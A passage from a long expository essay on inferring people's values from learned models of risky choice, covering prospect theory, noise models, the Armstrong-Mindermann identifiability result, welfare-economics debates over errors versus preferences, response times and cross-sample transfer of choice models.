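so that $50 has 35% of the utility of $100. The corresponding figure is 47% if the person compares everything with having nothing, and 60% under expected utility. The exponent rises to about 1.5, and the 50% chance of $100 is now worth about $63. One answer from one person has thus produced values of $39, $53 and $63, depending on what the observer assumes about how they arrived at it.

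The agreement Bleichrodt and colleagues found between the two methods is good evidence that the correction removes something that isn't preference, since the methods had no other reason to converge. It doesn't show that the corrected utilities are right, because both methods could share an error that the correction leaves in place. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the corrected utilities for cases where the analyst can't work through the inconsistencies with the client, and a machine that learns from recorded behaviour usually can't do that either.

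### One choice share, two degrees of risk aversion

Re-estimating utility can also go wrong because of the noise. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $1 otherwise, against $5 for sure. They use a standard utility function with a single parameter ω for risk aversion,

u(x) = x^(1−ω) / (1−ω)

with the logarithm of x taking its place at ω = 1. Anyone with ω below 0.19 prefers the gamble, and anyone above prefers the $5. The more risk-averse a person is, the less often they should take the gamble. Under the usual noise formula, with β = 1, the predictions are these:

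| Risk aversion ω | Cash value of the gamble | Predicted share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 25% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 1.15 | $1.37 | 25% |
| 3 | $1.05 | 39% |

The share falls until ω reaches about 0.75 and then climbs back towards 50%. As ω grows, the formula shrinks the utilities of $1, $5 and $60 towards zero, along with the difference between the two options. The noise stays the same size and eventually outweighs that difference, so the formula predicts that an extremely cautious person will choose almost at random.

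An observer who sees a person choose the gamble 25% of the time cannot tell whether that person values it at $2.80 or $1.37. If somebody offers $2 for the gamble, a machine acting for the person should refuse if the value is $2.80 and accept if it is $1.37.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the same problem arises for every pair of gambles in which greater risk aversion favours one gamble and neither dominates the other. Their proof covers the two most widely used families of utility function and any noise added independently to the utility of each option. The problem gets worse as the stakes rise. When all the payoffs are multiplied by a growing factor, the turning point in this example falls from 0.75 towards 0.19, the level at which the person is indifferent. With very large payoffs, an analyst choosing the best-fitting ω could hardly assign anything above 0.19 to a person who usually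 takes the safe option, however cautious that person is.

Their remedy is to move the noise from the options to the person. In a random parameter model, the person's risk aversion wobbles from one choice to the next, and each time they take whichever option is better at that moment's level. For the gamble above, the formula is

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ × (ω − 0.19)))

where a larger λ means a smaller wobble. This probability always falls as ω rises. Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both models to an earlier experiment with 253 participants. The usual noise formula gave an average ω of 0.66, and the random parameter model gave 0.75. Among the most risk-averse participants the figures were 1.46 and 1.87. Nobody knows these people's true risk aversion, so the gap only shows how much depends on where the noise goes, but it is widest among the most cautious, as the theory predicts. They found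 the same anomaly in models of patience, where it made almost no difference to the estimates.

A second question can often settle the ambiguity. Offered an even chance of $1 or $10 against a sure $3, the person with ω = 0.5 should take the gamble 67% of the time and the person with ω = 1.15 should take it 49% of the time. Estimating a separate reward for each outcome also removes the ambiguity, since raising the reward of $60 alone always makes a gamble that includes it more attractive. But that requires many more choices from each person, and a single curvature parameter is tempting when choices are few. Neural expected utility, neural prospect theory and the mixture of theories all turn values into choice shares with the usual noise formula, so an engineer who reuses that formula and fits one risk-aversion number per person will have the same problem.

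### Feeding in rewards as if they were payoffs

The second option works with any of the models, including those without a utility function. The observer proposes a number for each outcome, enters these numbers into the model as payoffs, and searches for the numbers that best predict the person's choices.

With prospect theory, this is equivalent to the first option, expressed in different units. For the person who is indifferent between $50 and a 60% chance of $100, Tversky and Kahneman's curves for the crowd predict indifference only if the $100 is entered as 117 when the $50 is entered as 50. So $100 matters to this person as much as $117 would to a typical participant, if $50 means the same to both. The crowd's utility curve gives the same ratio of utilities for 117 and 50 as the exponent of 1.08 gave for $100 and $50.

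The method assumes that every outcome has a place on the dollar scale of the training data. To infer what a concert ticket is worth to someone, the observer must assume that the person treats a chance of getting the ticket as participants treated the same chance of getting some sum, say $40. The model's response to a loss of $40 also comes from people who did not stand to lose that money. If a candidate reward lies outside the range of payoffs in the experiment, the model is extrapolating.

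Rewards also need the right zero point if the model treats losses differently from gains. Adding 10 to the reward of every outcome changes many of such a model's predictions, though it changes none under expected utility. The observer therefore has to work out which outcomes the person regards as losses, as well as how much they want each one. That may be easy for a concert ticket, but it is much less clear whether a pay rise smaller than last year's counts as a gain.

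### Flat stretches and switches in the mixture of theories

The mixture of theories is the obvious candidate for this treatment because it predicts about as well as any model that people can read. However, its architecture could make the search for a reward fail in two ways. The argument below is based on the published design and uses invented numbers, not experimental results.

Suppose the model's fixed share for a gamble beaten on every payoff is 10%, and a person chooses between a concert ticket and an even chance of $20 or $40. If the ticket is worth more than $40 to them, the model gives a 90% probability that they take it, whether it is worth $41 or $400. If it is worth less than $20, the probability is 10%, however little it is worth. Seeing the person take the ticket makes it more likely that they value it above $40, but gives no evidence of how far above. The fit is flat in both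 ranges, so a search that follows its slope has no direction to move in.

The consequences are more serious for choices without risk. A certain outcome has only one payoff, so in a choice between two certain outcomes the better one always beats the worse one completely. Every purchase in the cereal example is a choice between certain outcomes. A shopper who slightly prefers wheat might buy it on 62% of trips, but the mixture can predict only 90% or 10%, whatever rewards the observer enters. After a hundred trips the observer would be almost certain that the shopper prefers wheat but would have learned nothing about how strongly. With noisy rationality, despite its faults, the observer could estimate the strength of the preference from the 62%.

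An experimenter can avoid the flat stretches by choosing the questions well. If the choice is between the ticket and an even chance of $5 or $400, the ticket's value falls between the two payoffs, where the model does compare values. A machine that only observes people's behavior can't choose the questions.

The second difficulty comes from the gating networks, which respond to the payoffs of both gambles. In a search for the reward, the payoffs are the candidate rewards, so each new candidate can alter the model of the person as well as the worth of the outcome. Leaving aside the gate for probability weights, if a prize x in gamble A becomes more valuable, the log-odds of choosing A change at the rate

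β × [π(p) × u′(x) + (dm/dx) × D]

Here m is the share of the first utility function in the blend, and D is how much more gamble A gains than gamble B when the first function replaces the second. The first term is positive because a better prize makes the gamble more attractive. The second term can have either sign, and the design does not keep it smaller than the first.

Suppose people can take a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing $10, or decline it and get nothing. Let one utility function weight gains and losses equally and the other weight losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, both with an exponent of 0.88, and let β = 1. At a prize of $15, with all the weight on the first function, the model predicts that 84% of people take the gamble. If raising the prize to $20 moves the gate to an even blend of the two functions, the predicted share drops to 69%, although the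 gamble is strictly better. If the gate then stays at that blend, the share returns to 84% at a prize of about $23. An observer who sees 84% therefore cannot tell whether the prize is worth $15 or $23 to the person.

Anyone with the model could raise one payoff at a time and check whether the fitted gates ever move this fast. This is worth checking because Peterson and colleagues report that the largest payoff is among the best predictors of which utility function the model uses. They also found that the switch between utility functions is the most important of the model's context effects, so an engineer who froze the gate to keep the inference well behaved would lose much of the model's accuracy. The unconstrained network carries the same risk less visibly, because nothing in it guarantees that a better prize attracts more people.

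The engineer can avoid both problems when the outcomes are amounts of money. The gates and the dominance check can keep using the dollar amounts, while the candidate reward enters only the final sum, as in the first option. The person's choices then provide evidence about r alone, and the gates don't change during the search. Other outcomes, such as a concert ticket, have no dollar amount, so the engineer must again guess one.

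### Asking a simulator to act on a goal

The third option does not use a dollar scale. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments to predict what each participant did next. Because such a model takes text as input, the observer can describe a goal as easily as a payoff. The observer could write "this person prefers oats to wheat", get the model's probability for each choice, repeat this with the opposite preference, and put the two results into Bayes' rule.

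Other systems already do this with ordinary language models. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the program describes a situation to a language model and prompts it to estimate how likely each action would be, separately under each hypothesis about the agent's preferences. For each hypothesis, the program rescales the estimates for the possible actions to sum to one, then does the Bayesian arithmetic itself. In *AutoToM* (2025), the prompt lists a person's goal, beliefs and action, and the language model labels the action as likely or unlikely. The prompt also includes hints, such as what someone who wants to hinder another person will probably do, so part of that observation model is written by hand.

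These systems rely on what a language model has learned about how people act. Centaur is attractive because it was fitted to real choices, including errors. Using it for reward inference assumes that when the stated goal changes, it still predicts how real people with the new goal would behave.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2026) casts doubt on this. Liu and Ding tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. In one of them, participants chose which trees to plant in two gardens and learned from the results which kind grew well where. When the instructions were removed, Centaur still predicted human choices better than specialised cognitive models did on all four tasks. It also did so when the instructions were replaced with an order to answer J every time, although a model that obeyed the order would have predicted those choices very badly. When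 given only the participants' past responses, Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks.

The original instructions improved Centaur's predictions in every comparison, so it makes some use of them. An order to press J is also unusual in a psychology experiment, and ignoring it is arguably the right way to predict people who never received it. But if a model can predict the next choice mostly from earlier ones, changing the goal may barely affect its prediction. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to buying oats if the shopper prefers oats and 0.78 if the shopper prefers wheat. After seeing the shopper buy oats, an observer who started at even odds would put the probability that the shopper prefers oats at only 50.6%. The model could therefore predict choices very well and still be nearly useless for inferring values.

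Today's language models follow instructions far better than the one underneath Centaur, and one of them might respond correctly to a stated goal. It might instead describe what a sensible person with that goal would do, leaving out the errors the simulator was meant to reproduce. Liu and Ding don't distinguish these possibilities, because in their data, everyone doing the same task had the same goal. To test this, experimenters could repeat the grid experiment with different point values for different participants, tell the simulator each participant's point values, and check whether its predictions changed as much as the participants' choices did.

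## Which part of the fitted pattern is error and which is preference?

An engineer who inverts a learned choice model has to decide which fitted patterns are errors a machine should correct and which are preferences it should respect. In the running example, prospect theory predicts that a person will take the 5% chance of $100 over the sure $7 in 88% of cases. If the extra weight on the 5% is an error, the $7 is really worth more to this person, and a machine choosing for them should take it. If the extra weight reflects something the person cares about, such as the thrill of a long shot, the machine should take the gamble. Both readings use the same fitted model and predict the same 88%.

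### Every reward fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that choices alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person as a pair, a planner p and a reward R, and call the pair compatible with the person's behaviour π if

p(R) = π

which means that the planner turns this reward into exactly what the person does. Their first theorem is that every behaviour and every reward have a compatible planner. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

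The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it still applies to an engineer who has a perfect choice model. Adding problems to choices13k brings a network closer to the true choice shares but doesn't help divide them into error and preference. Chan and colleagues' proof that a noisy agent's choice probabilities identify the reward doesn't contradict this, because their observer knows the planner.

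Armstrong and Mindermann give three degenerate pairs of planner and reward that fit any behaviour. In the first, the person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces the behaviour. In the second, the person is a perfect maximiser whose reward is 1 for whatever they actually do in each situation and 0 for everything else. In the third, the reward is −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, and the planner always picks the worst available action.

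The perfect maximiser has a counterpart for noisy choices, in which the reward for picking an option from a given pair is the logarithm of its choice share. In the running example, the rewards are −0.13 for the gamble and −2.12 for the $7, and noisy rationality with β = 1 converts them back into an 88% share for the gamble. An engineer could compute rewards this way from the unconstrained network's output, and no choice in the dataset would then show any bias.

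The practical danger is large. A machine's regret is the gap between what its actions achieve for the person and the best it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever a machine does, at least one possible reward makes its regret half as large as the worst possible. The observer can't rule out that reward, because every reward is compatible with the observed behaviour.

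Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this, measuring the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any program that outputs a compatible pair can be made to output the behaviour by adding one short instruction that applies the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The degenerate pairs come very close to that minimum, because a few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into a planner that always produces it, or into a reward for producing it.

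A believable account of a person has to contain much more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They therefore conjecture that believable pairs are more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong explanations. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to measure it, and somebody could design a language in which the true pair takes a single character.

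Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

No engineer would accept these pairs, and we can exclude them by assuming that more money is better than less and that a prize is worth the same whatever the alternative. But these assumptions don't come from the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, will be enough to infer the rest. These two are not enough for the running example, because both readings of the 88% satisfy them.

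### Arguments over the fitted patterns

Economists usually treat a flattening utility curve as a preference, since an extra $1,000 matters less to someone who already has plenty. That is hard to believe for choices13k, where the stakes are too small to noticeably change anyone's need for money. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) lists caution over small stakes among the patterns that standard consumer theory can't explain, and treats it as an open question whether this caution is a preference. But people may simply dislike uncertainty, even over a few dollars, in which case a machine that gambled on their behalf would be acting against their wishes.

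Arguments about loss aversion often draw on experiments with coffee mugs. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe one in which some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and could sell it back. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers, although everyone would leave with either a mug or money. Infante and colleagues point out that this apparently irrational difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. If losing a mug really hurts more than never having had one, both values may be right.

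This defence is weaker for choices13k. Participants couldn't lose real money, so the loss aversion that the models learned can't come from participants correctly forecasting how a real loss would feel. It may come from a habit that serves people well elsewhere, or participants may have been playing along with the experiment.

Bleichrodt and colleagues treat probability weighting as an error when they correct a client's utilities. Infante and colleagues ask what the error is supposed to be. Someone who has just read that an outcome has a probability of 1% will repeat "1%" if asked, so they don't hold a false belief. The usual argument for error is that weighting makes people inconsistent, and the best-known case is the Allais paradox. Consider these gambles, in the version that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed:

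| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to 2 and gamble 4 to 3. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the second pair of gambles only replaces an 89% chance of $500,000 in both gambles of the first pair with an 89% chance of nothing. It is consistent with prospect theory. In Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, going from a 99% chance to certainty adds 0.088 to the weight, while going from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009. Savage made the same choices himself, then switched from 4 to 3 after thinking about them. He could also have made his choices consistent by keeping 4 and switching from 1 to 2. If certainty has value in itself because it removes worry about the outcome, his original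 choices were not a mistake.

Context dependence matters most for the learned models, since much of their advantage over prospect theory comes from it. It looks like an error because $30 buys the same things whatever the other gamble pays. It can also lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves a machine with no best option to pick. The argument for calling it a preference is that people care about what they give up. Participants in choices13k usually learned what the other gamble would have paid, so they had reason to expect regret. Someone who wants to avoid regret is choosing among outcomes such as "$30 when I could have had $50", and may do so consistently.

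Choosing a dominated gamble is the clearest error on the list. Infante and colleagues, who are sceptical of most claims about mistakes, accept that households make a similar one when complicated tariffs lead them to overpay for identical energy. Even so, a participant who chose a dominated gamble while playing for a tenth of one payoff may have decided that reading carefully wasn't worth the trouble. Bernheim and colleagues therefore prefer to call a choice "improvable" when somebody with the same goals and better means of pursuing them would choose differently. A sensible shortcut can lead to an improvable choice without being a mistake. This definition suits value learning because a machine that can read the tariffs effortlessly should correct the choice whether or not it was a mistake.

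### How welfare economists draw the line

Welfare economists faced this problem before AI researchers did, because they need to judge whether a policy makes people better off. The most cautious proposal does not divide behaviour into errors and preferences. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank option x above option y only if people never choose y when x is available. Under weak assumptions, this ranking contains no cycles and ranks at least as many options as any other criterion that never overrules people's choices.

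The criterion can't rank options when people choose between them inconsistently. Suppose one person values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. At a price of $5, they take the money when choosing but keep the mug when selling, so the criterion doesn't rank the two. Noisy choices leave many more pairs unranked. Some participants in choices13k picked gambles that were worse on every payoff, so the criterion couldn't rank even those pairs for the group as a whole. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that it often gives no answer, and they allow for refinements. In practice, economists discard choices that look unreliable and apply the criterion to the rest, so they still have to decide which choices are errors.

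Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, think that behaviour can reveal errors and preferences together, given a few uncontroversial assumptions. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads six times, and a person can either bet on tails, with a 45% chance of winning $1 if tails comes up, or bet on heads, with a 55% chance of winning $1 if heads comes up. The person bets on tails. If they want the best chance of winning the dollar, they must wrongly believe that the probability of tails is above 55%. An economist could instead assume that the person has a taste for betting on changes in coin flips, but Köszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky".

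An observer who knows about the error can use it to infer preferences. Suppose that after six heads the same person would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the other way round, and that after six tails they want the reverse. They put the blueberries on whichever side they think is due, so they prefer blueberries. An observer who attributed the bets to a taste for changes couldn't infer which fruit they prefer.

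Critics object that this imposes the economist's own assumptions on people. Köszegi and Rabin answer that every theory needs assumptions that behaviour can't confirm. For example, if a perfectly rational person always picks cake over a painful death, their choices can't rule out that they would be happiest if somebody imposed the death on them without offering a choice. Nobody believes this, but only an assumption rules it out. Like the perfect maximiser in Armstrong and Mindermann's list, the example works by letting the value of an outcome depend on what else was on offer.

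This approach works best when the error is a false belief about something measurable. It could work for the repeated trials in choices13k, where a participant who has just seen three wins may think a loss is due. It is much less helpful for probability weighting, because participants can read the correct odds on the screen.

Infante and colleagues object to "preference purification", their term for removing errors to find the true preferences underneath. They argue that it assumes every person contains a perfectly rational agent surrounded by a faulty psychological shell. They imagine a cafeteria customer, Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control, Joe may have no settled preference, because perfect reasoning may not determine whether cake is better than fruit. He could keep taking whichever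 is in front without breaking any rule of logic.

The example of the hurried shopper who buys more oats when they are at eye level assumed that the shopper really valued wheat half a unit more than oats. Some shoppers may have no such fixed value, but a program designed to find one will still produce an estimate.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a reply of sorts to *Behavioural welfare economics*. It defends purification on the basis of structural rationality, the requirement that a person's preferences fit together, whatever mental process produced them. This avoids any claim about an agent inside the person. But as the Allais paradox shows, inconsistent preferences can often be made to fit together in more than one way, and structural rationality alone doesn't determine which to use.

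Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version, which they call regularisation. A professional deciding for a client can adjust the client's inconsistent answers to fit expected utility to get a workable model, without claiming to have found what the client really wanted. Bleichrodt and colleagues sometimes defend their corrections on these practical grounds. A machine that acts for people could do the same, but its designer should then treat the inferred reward as partly a product of the chosen model, and shouldn't expect more data to turn it into the person's own view.

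### Tasks with a known best answer

Evidence beyond ordinary choices can help, though each kind needs an assumption that connects it to the reward. The safest assumption is that people want more money. If every option pays a fixed amount, that assumption determines the right answer, and any pattern in the wrong answers must come from the planner.

The economist Ryan Oprea applied this idea to risky choice in 2024. According to Bernheim and colleagues, Oprea gave participants ordinary gambles as well as tasks that looked the same but involved no risk, and found the patterns of prospect theory in both. Oprea concluded that theories of risk preference built to explain these patterns should play no role in judging people's welfare. If so, an engineer should treat probability weighting as an error and correct it.

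Bernheim and colleagues tested this reasoning in experiments with more than 4,000 people. In a typical risky task, participants chose between a bag of tickets with a 50% chance of $30 and a bag that paid $14 or $16 for certain. In the matching risk-free task, every ticket in the first bag paid "0.5 × $30", or exactly $15, so anyone who did the multiplication knew which bag to take. The sure amount was $1 above the other bag's average payout in half the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so a person who always maximised the average payout would choose the sure amount 50% of the time.

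The first results matched Oprea's. Participants picked the sure amount in 76% of the risky tasks and its counterpart in 64% of the risk-free tasks. Both kinds of task also showed the common ratio effect, in which people become more willing to gamble when the experimenter divides both options' chances of winning by five. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this. The effect was 17 percentage points in the risky tasks and 14 points in the risk-free ones.

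The similarity faded when participants understood the tasks better. In some conditions, they filled in a table of each bag's odds and payments just before choosing. In others, they saw an on-screen reminder that the task involved no risk. One experiment used a presentation modelled on Oprea's, with and without such a reminder.

| Condition | Sure amount chosen, risky tasks | Counterpart chosen, risk-free tasks | Wrong answers, risk-free tasks |
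|---|---|---|---|
| No table before choosing | 76% | 64% | 24% |
| Table before choosing | 74% | 55% | 11% |
| Reminder of no risk | 77% | 56% | 20% |
| Oprea's style | 78% | 60% | 31% |
| Oprea's style with reminder | 76% | 53% | 27% |

Caution in the risky tasks hardly changed, while its risk-free counterpart fell towards 50%. In 12% of the risk-free tasks where participants filled in the tables first, they described at least one bag as risky when it wasn't. They chose the counterpart of the sure amount 71% of the time in those cases, compared with 53% in the rest. Much of the original similarity between risky and risk-free choices therefore came from people who thought they were gambling.

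Banki and colleagues made a similar criticism, finding that the patterns in Oprea's risk-free tasks came disproportionately from people who had failed comprehension questions. Oprea suggested in response that these people were inattentive and took the same shortcuts in every task. If so, attentive people should also be less cautious about real gambles. But Bernheim and colleagues found that people without comprehension errors were slightly more cautious, choosing the sure amount 77% of the time, compared with 71% for the others.

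These results remove an argument for treating risk aversion as an error, but they don't show that it is a preference. People may make mistakes about real gambles that don't arise in multiplication. The experimenter can set the payoffs in a gamble but not how a person feels about risk, which is what the engineer wants to know. Simulated gridworlds avoid this difficulty because their programmers set the whole reward, but they use a simulated agent instead of a person. With real people, an observer can use a known reward to infer the planner only for the task at hand. Applying that planner to other tasks assumes that people make the same errors in them.

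### Letting people revise their choices

Another way to find errors is to ask people whether they endorse their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first showed participants rules for choosing. One rule was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you also choose A over C. With real money at stake, participants could let a rule make the relevant choice for them or choose for themselves. They then chose between gambles that tempted them to break the rules. Anyone who had broken a rule they had selected could then change their choices, give up the rule, do some of both, or leave the conflict unresolved.

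About 85% of participants wanted to follow the standard rules. Only about 10% accepted control rules with the opposite conclusion (if A beats B and B beats C, choose C over A), so they weren't agreeing with everything the experimenter offered. But selecting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. When they saw their violations, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they left the conflict unresolved.

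The average combines rules with very different results. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They found that people corrected violations of the standard rule more often than violations of its control rule for transitivity and for independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that someone who picks A from three options should still pick A when one of the other two is removed. They found no reliable difference for four other rules, including the independence axiom and stochastic dominance. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with smaller effects.

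This supports treating cyclic choices, which the unconstrained network can reproduce and prospect theory can't, as errors. It doesn't support correcting probability weighting, which violates the independence axiom. Bayle and colleagues note that other researchers found that people stuck to their violations of that axiom even after reading Savage's arguments for it. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues also let people revise conflicting choices and rules. Of the violations they could classify clearly, they judged roughly 70% intentional and 30% mistakes.

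People didn't reliably revise choices that violated stochastic dominance, even though choosing a dominated gamble gives up money for nothing. Bayle and colleagues suggest that some violations are too complicated for people to recognise even when somebody points them out. So when someone revises a choice, that is fairly good evidence that the original was an error, but an unrevised choice may be either a considered preference or an error the person still doesn't see. Giving the second answer more authority than the first is also an assumption, though Nielsen and Rehbeck sensibly argue that people have more information by then.

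Checking rules one at a time can also miss inconsistencies. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that a finite set of choices can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still fit no utility function. A person who made such choices would have nothing to revise, but an observer who assumed expected utility would misread them.

### Response times

People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better for them and slowly when the options are close. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses this to address a weakness of choice shares, which is that the option chosen more often may not be the one preferred on average. Suppose a shopper prefers wheat by one unit on 60% of trips and oats by three units on the other 40%. The shopper buys wheat more often, but on average prefers oats by 0.6 units. Fitting a noisy-rationality model to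 these choices would give a preference for wheat, because the model assumes noise of a particular shape.

The response times reveal the problem. The shopper takes oats quickly, when the leaning is strong, and wheat slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that an observer can infer a preference for wheat without assuming any shape for the noise if

P(wheat chosen by time t) ≥ P(oats chosen by time t) for every t, with ">" for at least one t

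Only strong leanings produce choices by an early cut-off t, while a later one also includes choices from weaker leanings. If wheat is ahead at every cut-off, the average leaning must favor wheat too. Here oats lead among the fast choices, so the condition fails and the observer should withhold judgment. When the condition holds, choice shares and response times together support a conclusion that the shares alone couldn't. With stronger assumptions about the noise, response times can also help predict choices between options the person hasn't yet compared.

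Response times help separate decision noise from the average leaning, but that average may contain a bias. If a hurried shopper grabs the oats at eye level, an observer would take the speed as a sign of a strong preference for oats. An engineer can therefore use response times to help replace the standard noise formula, but not to decide whether to correct probability weighting, which would shift the leaning in the same way on every trial. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) extend the approach to surveys and also use response times to quantify biases in people's answers.

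### Stated uncertainty

People can also report how sure they are of a choice. Bernheim and colleagues cite work by the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber for the finding that less confident people respond more weakly when the details of a task change. The flat middle of a probability weighting curve describes a weak response to changes in probability. If uncertainty causes that flatness, the curve looks more like the result of an imperfect attempt to value the gamble than a preference.

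Bernheim and colleagues tested whether low confidence identifies choices that could be improved. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They took the safer option in 43% of the risky choices they rated below 50, which were 11% of the total, and in 78% of the rest. The common ratio effect was 19 points among the confident choices and reversed to −15 points among the others. This test would therefore classify risk aversion as preference and its absence as error, the opposite of Oprea's conclusion. When participants had low confidence, they also responded more strongly to the details of risky tasks, and they responded less strongly only in risk-free tasks.

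People mean different things by low confidence. In a follow-up with 600 people, Bernheim and colleagues explained eight possible reasons for it and asked participants to rate how well each applied. For half of the risky choices, the top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly, which is true of any gamble and doesn't imply a poor decision. Reasons that do imply one, such as misunderstanding the options or using an unreliable shortcut, came top for only 22% of risky choices, compared with 52% of risk-free ones. They then used a more careful question from Enke and colleagues, about how certain people are that a choice is their best decision, given their preferences and the available information. With that wording, the figure for risky choices rose only to 38%.

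An observation model that gave less weight to every hesitant choice would therefore discard many sound decisions to take a risk, and the inferred reward would make people look more cautious than they are. Asking whether someone understood the options should work better. In the risk-free tasks, people who filled in the table correctly then picked the larger payment 97% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Still, a quarter of the wrong choices followed a correctly filled table. In the risky tasks, people chose the safer option 75% of the time when their tables were correct and 67% when they were not, so leaving out the choices with incorrect tables made caution slightly more common. This is evidence against correcting risk aversion as a simple misunderstanding of the gamble.

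## How well do the models predict new gambles and new groups of people?

Peterson and colleagues tested their models on choice problems held back from training, but these came from the same computer program as the training problems, and the participants came from the same online marketplace. A harder test uses the same gambles with different people, for example by fitting a model to answers from France and using it to predict answers from Peru. Changing both the gambles and the people is harder still, and value learning almost always involves both changes, because the person whose values a machine is learning didn't take part in the experiment and won't be choosing between its gambles.

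### Moving a model from one study to another

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) compared models under all these conditions in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They collected 44 samples of answers from 14 papers, including one in which people in 30 countries answered nearly the same questions. For each gamble, which had two possible prizes, participants stated their certainty equivalent, the sure amount they would find just as good. The samples range from 72 to 8,906 answers, and many differ in their gambles as well as their participants.

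The models were two theories and two general-purpose learning methods. Expected utility had one adjustable number, for the curvature of utility, and cumulative prospect theory had four. The learning methods, which Andrews and colleagues call black boxes, were a random forest and kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a gamble mainly from the answers for similar gambles. Neither learning method is a neural network like those researchers fitted to choices13k, so the results are only indirect evidence about those networks.

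When the models learned from nine tenths of a sample and predicted the rest, each black box beat both theories in 38 of the 44 samples. The margin was small on average, with cumulative prospect theory's error 6% larger than the random forest's and expected utility's 21% larger. This test is easy for a black box because, with a random split, the training data usually include some answers about every gamble.

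Transfer error is a model's error on a sample other than the one it learned from. Some samples are harder to predict than others, so Andrews and colleagues also divide the transfer error by the smallest error that any of the models achieves when fitted directly to the new sample:

transfer shortfall = e(f_A, B) / min e(g_B, B)

Here f_A is the model fitted to sample A, e(f_A, B) is its typical error in dollars on sample B, and the minimum is over all the models g, each fitted to B. A 2023 version of the paper calls this ratio the normalized transfer error. If a model fitted to French answers is off by $10 in Peru, and the best model fitted to the Peruvian answers is off by $4, the shortfall is 10/4 = 2.5.

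With 44 samples, there are 1,892 ways to train on one and test on another. Andrews and colleagues computed the shortfall for every pair and took the 5th and 95th percentiles. The range between them also serves as a forecast for a sample that nobody has collected yet. Suppose a 45th sample arrives, and any of the 45 could equally well have been the last to arrive. Training on an old sample and testing on the new one is then like drawing a random pair from the 1,980 pairs among all 45. A fraction 43/45 of those pairs don't involve the new sample, and at least 90% of that fraction lie within the range. The new shortfall therefore falls within the range with a probability of at least

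0.90 × 43/45 = 0.86

This holds for any model, however much the samples differ. The table gives the ranges for the shortfall and two related measures. The last column divides the transfer error by the same model's error after refitting to the new sample.

| Model | Transfer error | Transfer shortfall | Error relative to refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
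| Cumulative prospect theory | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The models barely differ at the lower ends, so a black box often transfers well. The random forest predicted better than cumulative prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, though rarely by much. When it predicted worse, its error was sometimes much larger, up to 32.8 times that of cumulative prospect theory. Expected utility is the weakest of the four models within a sample but has the lowest upper end for the shortfall.

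Training on three samples at once narrowed but did not close the gap between theories and black boxes. When Andrews and colleagues also allowed for a new sample that resembles some of the old ones much more than others, the worst-case limit on the error was still lower for cumulative prospect theory than for the random forest.

### New people are easier than new gambles

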